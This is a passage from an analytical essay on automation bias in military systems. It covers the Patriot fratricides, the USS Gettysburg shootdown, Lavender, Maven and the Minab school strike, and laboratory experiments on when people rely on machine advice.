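After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of air defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's team gave two main explanations for the shootdowns. The first was what it called "undisciplined automation", in which designers had automated whatever they could and left the crew to watch for mistakes, a job that people do badly. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. The second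 was automation bias among the crews. Armed Forces Journal reported that the team was careful not to blame the crews too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's own board criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training that drilled crews in set procedures at the expense of critical thinking. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automated one, even with people at the controls.

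Hawley warned of such trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later said that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. A warning written 11 years in advance is much better evidence for this explanation than Hawley's later description of the shootdowns as "incidents waiting to happen", which could be a product of hindsight. The evidence would be stronger still if we knew how many similar warnings about other weapons were not followed by accidents. Hawley also had a professional interest in the remedy, since the laboratory spent the next five years working on Patriot training and controls.

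*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases, puts more weight than Hawley does on how armed forces buy and develop software. This is partly a difference of emphasis, since Hawley also complains that the Pentagon sets a system's requirements at the outset and then struggles to act on what users learn later. But the difference affects the remedy, because retraining crews does not correct classification criteria that are too broad.

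The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to an engagement, and taught trainees how to query Patriot's classifications. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, went further and took away their authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to fire. Within weeks, American forces had gone from trusting Patriot too much to barely using it. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force, that training was not much longer, and that crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when something unexpected happened.

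Hawley is not against automatic weapons, and thinks a mass ballistic missile attack would overwhelm crews who tried to control each engagement. Hawley believes trust should build up through experience and will always be "situation-specific".

### How much an alarm is worth

Some simple arithmetic supports this view. Take again the hypothetical warning system that catches 99 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and let the share of hostile aircraft vary. If *p* is the proportion of all tracks that are hostile, the proportion of alarms that are right is

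0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

| Hostile tracks | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

The warning system is equally good in every row, but a crew should not trust its alarms equally in all of them. They should doubt most alarms when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and believe nearly all of them during a heavy attack.

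Patriot's alarms in 2003 differed in a similar way. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, observes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that nobody perceived a threat from anti-radiation missiles in the area. If there were none, *p* was zero, and every alarm for one was false however accurate the software. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, however. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the main fighting, and nine destroyed ballistic missiles. If the F/A-18 is counted as the tenth engagement of a supposed ballistic missile, that classification was right nine times out of ten. The classification "anti-radiation missile" led to one engagement, and it was wrong. Crews who had learned to "trust the Patriot system" had no reason to treat the two classifications differently.

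Eleven engagements are far too few to show how often Patriot made mistakes. Two errors in 11 is 18 percent, but if the engagements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The figure also leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked correctly and any false alarms that crews recognised and ignored, neither of which would lead to an inquiry. The crews in the nine successful engagements had presumably learned the same trust in the same schools, and it served them well.

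An inquiry can establish how an accident happened. Investigators of the Tornado's loss had wreckage, a flight recorder and witnesses from both countries. No survey would have uncovered the odd sequence that killed White, in which radar interference, a standby rule and an ambiguous order combined. Researchers need experiments to find out how often people accept wrong alarms, because in experiments they can count the correct decisions as well as the mistakes.

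### Two minutes in the Red Sea

The *Gettysburg* carries Aegis, a highly automated system that tracks aircraft and missiles and controls the ship's weapons. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Aegis and Patriot as a case study of how organisational policy affects automation bias. In December 2024 the ship was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group. The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight Yemen's Houthi rebels, and the *Gettysburg*, which had been operating elsewhere, followed four days later.

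The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Shukla draws a chronology from it, given here in universal time for 21 December. Local time was three hours ahead, so the shooting itself took place early on the 22nd:

- **6:15 p.m.** The *Gettysburg* reports losing Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Service returns just after 9.
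- **8:03 p.m.** American jets report that they have released their weapons on the first strike against the Houthis. More drones and missiles approach, and commanders reassign some of the jets to defend the ships.
- **9:51 p.m.** The last strike aircraft lands. Defensive patrols, refuelling aircraft and a radar plane are still in the air.
- **11:23 p.m.** The *Gettysburg* detects two incoming tracks.
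- **11:24 p.m.** The ship announces that it is engaging and fires a missile in self-defence. It fires another at the second track about 40 seconds later.

In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck puts the launches slightly later, at 11:25 and 11:26. Either way, the crew had at most two or three minutes.

The tracks were F/A-18F Super Hornets that had been refuelling other aircraft and were coming in to land. The first was down to 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew assumed the missile was aimed at a Houthi weapon until it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. Seck reports that the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet without firing, and that the strike group's battle watch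 captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Equipment problems had been building for weeks. In the week before the shooting, the ship's IFF failed an average of 11 times a day, and in the last five hours the crew reset it five times without telling the strike group. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead also had radar problems.

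The ship and the air wing had also operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. A strike group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration". Members of the air wing could not remember anyone from the air defence commander's staff attending the rehearsal for the strike. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and these left out the plan for defensive aircraft.

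### How far automation was to blame

Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado a missile, whereas the Super Hornets appeared on screen aboard the *Gettysburg* as "unknown" and, by these accounts, people took them for missiles. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, an unknown object flying toward the ship would almost certainly have been hostile, which would have put the situation in the bottom row of the table above or beyond it.

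The faulty IFF made matters worse, because a missing friendly reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the equipment keeps failing. Suppose that one track in ten is hostile, and that the IFF faults raise the proportion of friendly aircraft that look hostile from 1 percent to 20 percent. The share of alarms that are correct then falls from about 92 percent to about 35 percent. Nothing on the screen changes, so operators who do not know about the faults will trust the alarms as much as before.

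Investigators partly blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. This resembles an error of omission, in which people miss something because the machine gave no warning. However, the investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the ship knew.

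Hindsight may have influenced that judgement, as it did the Army's view of the Patriot director. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, but accepted that physiological and psychological factors might have reduced the crew's understanding of events. Writing months later, the investigators could gather all the evidence that the jets were friendly, but on the night it was scattered among several people, who had just spent hours defending the ships against missiles and drones.

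Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives software a larger role. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO before the investigation became public, Eyer explains that Aegis will not let a ship fire at a target that returns a valid encrypted IFF reply, so the automation should have stopped the crew from making this mistake. Eyer believes that faults in the ship's software, which the Navy had not disclosed to the crew, delayed IFF replies and two other kinds of identifying message. Eyer relies on unnamed sources and is likely to sympathise with a fellow cruiser captain. But Navy officials later confirmed part of the story, telling reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board" and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

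None of this appears in the summary the Navy published with the investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. Eyer had warned that the Navy tends to single out one captain to avoid awkward questions about everything else. The destroyer USS *John S. McCain*'s collision with a tanker in 2017 is a precedent. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. In the *Gettysburg* case, though, the full investigation also criticised people above the captain. It found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. When signing off the investigation, the fleet commander admitted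 failing to assess the accumulated risk.

Automation was therefore a cause of the shooting, mainly because identification equipment failed and the operators on watch did not know. But the shooting is a weak example of people trusting an autonomous weapon too much, because a crew with much simpler equipment might also have fired if they had missed the briefing and believed that every friendly jet was back on deck.

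The closest parallel with Patriot is the strike group's use of "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior says no. This puts the superior on the loop, supervising officers much as a Patriot crew supervises its system in automatic mode. Shukla argues that the arrangement suits a force whose equipment is all working, and that the known faults called for tighter control. The power to say no also depends on somebody using it in time. According to Eyer, at least one person said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough for anyone to act on it.

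## Reports from combat: Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The US Navy published its investigation of the *Gettysburg* shooting about a year later. The Israeli and American armed forces have released much less about the targeting software they have used in Gaza and Iran. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, who often rely on anonymous sources. These sources may have seen events first-hand, but readers cannot judge their motives or how much they saw. Officials who speak on the record tend to describe what the software can do and say little about its mistakes.

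### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that recommends people, rather than objects, as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of it based on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites the magazine's main charge that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices in the early days of the Gaza war, despite evidence that up to 10 percent of those choices were wrong.

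The officers said the army found the error rate by checking a sample of several hundred names before it approved wide use of the system. If the rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man, so the human in the loop added almost nothing to the software's judgement.

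According to +972, the army did not require these officers to examine the data behind a recommendation, so they may have relied on Lavender without trusting it. Training might help officers who trusted Lavender too readily, but it would do little for officers whose superiors wanted quick approvals.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because analysts may not have followed the rules thoroughly. Logs of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would help considerably to resolve the question.

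### What the Maven Smart System does

American officials have described their targeting software more openly. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. The system grew out of an image-analysis project that the US military began in 2017, and it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data in one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference that Maven also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons, and that commanders can act on the suggestion in the same program. Klare (2026) reports Stanley's talk in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* and adds that Maven can rank targets by importance and draw up new lists after reviewing the damage from earlier strikes.

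Maven speeds up targeting, a process that used to be slow and involve many people. As Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists then match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

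Maven may also make its own output harder to check. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Staff no longer have to compare several screens, but they may have fewer independent sources to check Maven's output against.

Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir built into Maven. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that makes the other components easier to use and does not recommend targets itself. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how American forces were using Maven in Iran. Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance,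 and by May the Pentagon had barred the company and recruited other AI companies.

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days and called all of them legitimate, although The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

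### The strike on Minab

On the first day of the war a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Satellite images, officials and anonymous sources together give the following sequence:

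- **2013 to 2018.** Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Images from three years later show a fence and a separate entrance, and one from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. Anyone can check this part of the story.
- **2019.** An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators had found.
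- **Before the strike.** Alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform warned that intelligence was years old and needed checking again. Senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN and whom The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites.
- **28 February.** Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) attributes these findings to the military's preliminary investigation, as The New York Times reported it. Two anonymous sources also told Reuters about the old data, in Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*.

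The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Stale entries were a familiar problem well before Maven took its present form. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

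The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by late November. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays what officials involved in an internal review told Bloomberg about it.

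Estimates of the number of dead vary:

| Killed | Who gave the figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Ali and Stewart |
| At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 | UN and Iranian officials | Air Force Times |
| 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media | The New Arab |
| At least 175 people | Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch |
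| At least 123 children | Bloomberg | Erfan |
| 156 civilians, including 120 children | No source given | O'Connor |

The number 168 is given once as the total killed and once as the number of children killed, so someone may have misreported it. Most of the totals come from Iranian officials, whose government is a party to the war. Human Rights Watch did a partial check of its own, reviewing lists with dozens of names and matching some of them to details on body bags and caskets.

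### Whether Maven was to blame

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) expands on this view, drawing mostly on anonymous former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They think the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, so no software would have been needed to find it. Analysts then overlooked the new walls or failed to record them. Software that compares satellite images might have caught the change, but staff would normally request a comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

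Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He knows the work, but he also has some stake in the reputation of military AI. He told Albergotti that people may come to rely too much on software's output and cut short their own review.

Other observers blame the pace that Maven made possible. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Defense One argues that the failure to check the old data shows that targeting had become too fast for people to verify the data. The failure alone doesn't show this. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the database, so people had also missed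 the change when they weren't rushed.

CNN's three sources support the argument about speed more strongly. If officials dismissed warnings for "expediency", they had reason to know that the data was old and went ahead to save time. But the hurry may have come from the order to attack on a large scale, and they might have skipped the same checks if they had been using paper files.

The internal review, as Bloomberg's sources described it, does not establish which of these explanations is correct. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, blames AI alone in his headline, but the findings he relays also include outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the Minab site before the strike. Staff used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some reportedly expected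 Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

If that last detail is right, it is the best evidence that misplaced trust contributed to the deaths. In Lee and See's terms, the trust was not specific enough. Maven may have deserved trust for combining data and matching weapons to targets, but that was no reason to expect it to detect an old record. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets rest on stale data. A program that detects 90% of stale entries would leave one unflagged, while one that does not check for them would leave all ten. An unflagged target looks the same on screen in both cases, so staff who wrongly believe the program makes this check would underestimate the chance that such a target rests on stale data by a factor of about ten.

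Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it nevertheless added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, though Maven still cannot correct the official database. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Palantir and the military made dozens of changes to the software. Central Command also tightened its review procedures and began using more public information about civilian activity near targets.

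The new functions may well prevent another Minab. They will also give staff a better reason to treat the absence of a warning as approval. How far that is justified depends on how many stale entries the software still misses, and the published accounts of the changes don't include that number.

### An intelligence report on a Chinese ship

At Minab, staff may have read too much into the absence of a warning. In another episode of the same war, American forces nearly acted on a chatbot's false answer, according to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) for *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

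In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the report look like any other.

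The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source and is a judgement about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

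Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may fit the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's conclusion without noticing it was wrong, but it fits the commanders less well. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they knew a chatbot was involved, so they relied on its output without trusting or distrusting the chatbot itself. They trusted the analyst and the form of the report. Teaching them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had also given the source of its conclusion.

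Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always left out the uncertainty behind their sources. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. Different parts of the military also use different systems and safety procedures, and have no common standard for verifying AI output.

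People caught the error in this case, unlike at Minab. They had one ship to consider and some time before the boarding, whereas Central Command was preparing more than 1,000 strikes for a single day. This fits the view that speed and volume weaken human checks, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to establish it.

### Errors without a denominator

Like the Patriot inquiries, both stories start from an error, so they cannot show how often such errors occur. Nobody outside the US government knows how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran were based on old data, or how many mistakes Maven helped staff avoid. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports, citing CNN's sources, that similar errors had happened before, but it gives no figure for how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

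It would also help to know how staff perform without the software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. These numbers are two years old, and they compare the software with people, when the useful comparison is between people with the software and people without it. They also measure object recognition in images, which is not what failed at Minab.

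*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) comes closer to a comparison by looking at early military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the US military introduced AI into its targeting there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This weakens advocates' claim that AI has made strikes more precise, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the number or type of strikes may have changed at the same time.

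A lower error rate might not mean fewer dead civilians if software also increases the number of strikes. Suppose staff without software prepare 100 strikes a day and get 2 percent wrong, while staff with software prepare 1,000 and get 1 percent wrong. The software halves the error rate, but mistaken strikes rise from two a day to ten. Albergotti, who thinks automation may prove safer on balance, acknowledges that it could also produce deadly errors at scale.

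Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks a decision afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine makes it. A military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are helping. Military records probably contain much of the necessary evidence, such as when staff last reviewed a target and which alerts they dismissed. Journalists' sources can describe these records, but outsiders need to see them to produce any counts.

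### Drone crews in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers and crews have to decide how much to delegate to a machine while Russian troops hide from the drones and jam them. Some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, which is useful when jamming cuts the operator's radio link. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

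Matviyuk says that an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also leaves that decision to a person. The risk to civilians is separate from the problem of camouflage, which wastes a flight when software overlooks a hidden vehicle. Better detection of hidden vehicles would not be enough to justify removing the operator, because software may still mistake a bus for a military vehicle and kill its passengers. Matviyuk still wants drones to depend less and less on their operators, and his company is working on more autonomy.

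A program's confidence ratings might help an operator decide when to take over, but they can also mislead. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the results publicly, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

Matviyuk speaks on the record and from experience, but he runs a company that makes the drones, and he describes what they are designed to do. Crews may use the guidance more or less than their supplier intends. A crew that has lost its radio link must let the software steer or lose control of the drone, so its reliance on the guidance is weak evidence of trust. It would be more informative to know whether crews use the guidance when the link is working and they could fly the last stretch themselves.

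## Laboratory experiments on when people rely on machines

Participants in laboratory experiments can ignore the machine, unlike a drone crew that has lost its radio link. Researchers know the right answer in every case and decide how often the machine is wrong, so they can count how often participants accept bad advice and reject good advice. The drawback of these experiments is that no lives depend on participants' decisions.

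### How researchers measure trust

Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about the machine. This is inexpensive and lets researchers ask directly about the attitude that Lee and See call trust. To measure reliance, researchers record whether participants accept or override the machine's answer, or they ask for a decision, show the machine's advice and see whether the participant switches. Some researchers use physiological signals instead. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) mentions heart-rate variability and brain activity. Measuring these signals doesn't interrupt the task, but heart rate may change because the task is hard or frightening, not because trust has changed.

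These measures can disagree because, as Lee and See put it, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Timing also matters, because a questionnaire at the end of a session records a general impression, while acceptance happens case by case.

In a 2009 experiment, 24 people used an aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies in a simulation. Their trust in the aid was correlated with both how reliable they believed it to be and how much they relied on it, but those two measures were not correlated with each other.

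People may also fail to notice how a machine affects their performance. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* examined aids meant to help soldiers find vehicles. Performance depended strongly on whether the aid tended to miss targets or raise false alarms, how far away the targets were, and whether the soldier had to spot a vehicle or identify its type. Reported trust and workload changed much less. A questionnaire could therefore give the same result for an aid that helps soldiers and one that hinders them.

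### One hundred cases

Experiments that count how often people accept a machine's advice need to count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose that an aid labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 80 right. An operator accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the team gets 76 + 6 = 82 vehicles right, only two more than the aid alone. The operator has made 4 errors of disuse, by rejecting right answers, and 14 of misuse, by accepting wrong ones. An average trust score, such as four out of five, would not show either kind of error.

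The operator in this example accepts 90 answers. Two other operators who also accept 90 could do much better or worse:

| Operator | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Vehicles the team gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| One who spots more of the aid's mistakes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| One who cannot tell right answers from wrong | 72 | 18 | 74 |

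The operator who cannot tell them apart makes the team worse than the aid alone. In general, if *r* is the proportion of cases the aid gets right, *a* the proportion of its right answers that the operator accepts and *b* the proportion of its wrong answers that the operator accepts, the team's accuracy is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)

The operator improves on the aid only by correcting more answers than they spoil, which becomes harder as the aid gets more accurate. If the aid's accuracy rises to 95 percent and the original operator's habits stay the same, the operator will correct 1.5 mistakes in every 100 cases and spoil almost 5 right answers. The team will get about 92 right, three fewer than the aid would alone.

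### Explanations, labels and apologies

Experiments on automated military aids long predate the current generation of AI. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. The students had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids.

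Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust and made students rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust. The explanation probably made each mistake look like an understandable exception. To improve the team's accuracy, an explanation has to help people tell which answers are wrong. A general account of why an aid sometimes fails may only make them more forgiving.

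Flattering descriptions carry a similar risk. Randall Spain and James Bliss gave people one of two aids for finding hidden enemy targets. The researchers described the "Super Contrast Detector" as highly advanced, with sophisticated algorithms and superior test scores, and the "Contrast Detector" as a novice. According to Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009), participants were likely to confirm targets that the "expert" aid had falsely identified.

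Telling people how reliable an aid is helps them more than praising it. In the 2009 experiment on identifying friends and enemies, the researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their decisions to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others did. The figure they received was accurate because the researchers controlled the reliability. In the field, a figure from earlier trials may no longer apply, and a program's own confidence rating may be badly wrong, as the US Air Force found with its experimental targeting program.

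A machine that apologises for a mistake can regain people's trust without becoming more reliable. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot made an obvious mistake and then reacted with humanlike expressions and tone of voice. People judged it more trustworthy than a neutral version of the same robot that had made no mistake, apparently because the reaction suggested that it understood the situation. This may be harmless in a household robot, but a soldier needs to know whether somebody has fixed the fault, and a regretful tone of voice is not evidence of a repair.

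### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

Explanations look more promising when they concern a particular recommendation. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one. Participants used three displays in turn, one showing the plan alone, one adding the agent's reasons, and one adding both its reasons and its uncertainty. The plan the agent ranked best was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

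Participants performed better and reported more trust as the display showed more information, and their workload did not rise. Unlike the students at Cameron University, they could check the agent's reasons against information the agent lacked, which may explain why they benefited. A planner who sees that the software assumed a road was open, and knows it is closed, has grounds to reject that plan but not the software's other plans.

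The US Army tried similar displays designed for soldiers. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers two interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and the other for managing a team of robotic vehicles. In both, teams performed better and people calibrated their trust more appropriately as the interface showed more of how the agent worked. But other experiments from the period produced conflicting results about what to show. In some, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In another, showing the agent's reasons raised trust and adding uncertainty did not raise it further, and elsewhere users found a display with uncertainty harder to use. More information is therefore not always better, and designers have to test each display with the people who will use it.

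The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reached a similar conclusion from its explainable AI programme, a much larger effort that ended in 2021. The programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of reading explanations could also hinder users. No single technique suited every user and task. Users' preferences, like their reported trust, are therefore a poor guide to what helps them.

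### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook and colleagues studied people who could not check a robot's answers. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike.

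Participants did not know that the robot's advice was random. The robot had told them it could process such images but might make mistakes.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred as much to a robot on a screen as to one in the room. Online participants deferred in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answers as text, and in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid. People deferred more often when they thought the robot was intelligent or were unsure of their first answer.

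Switching answers was reasonable given what participants believed. They had seen the image only briefly, and the online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They never learned whether an answer was right, so they had no record by which to judge the robot. Their mistake was to assume the robot was skilled because of how it was introduced. The students at Cameron University, who did see their aid's mistakes, trusted it too little. The robot experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show that people defer more to robots than they would to a confident stranger.

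Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone task had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first may not help much unless people also have a way to check which answer is right.

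### Knowing a little about AI

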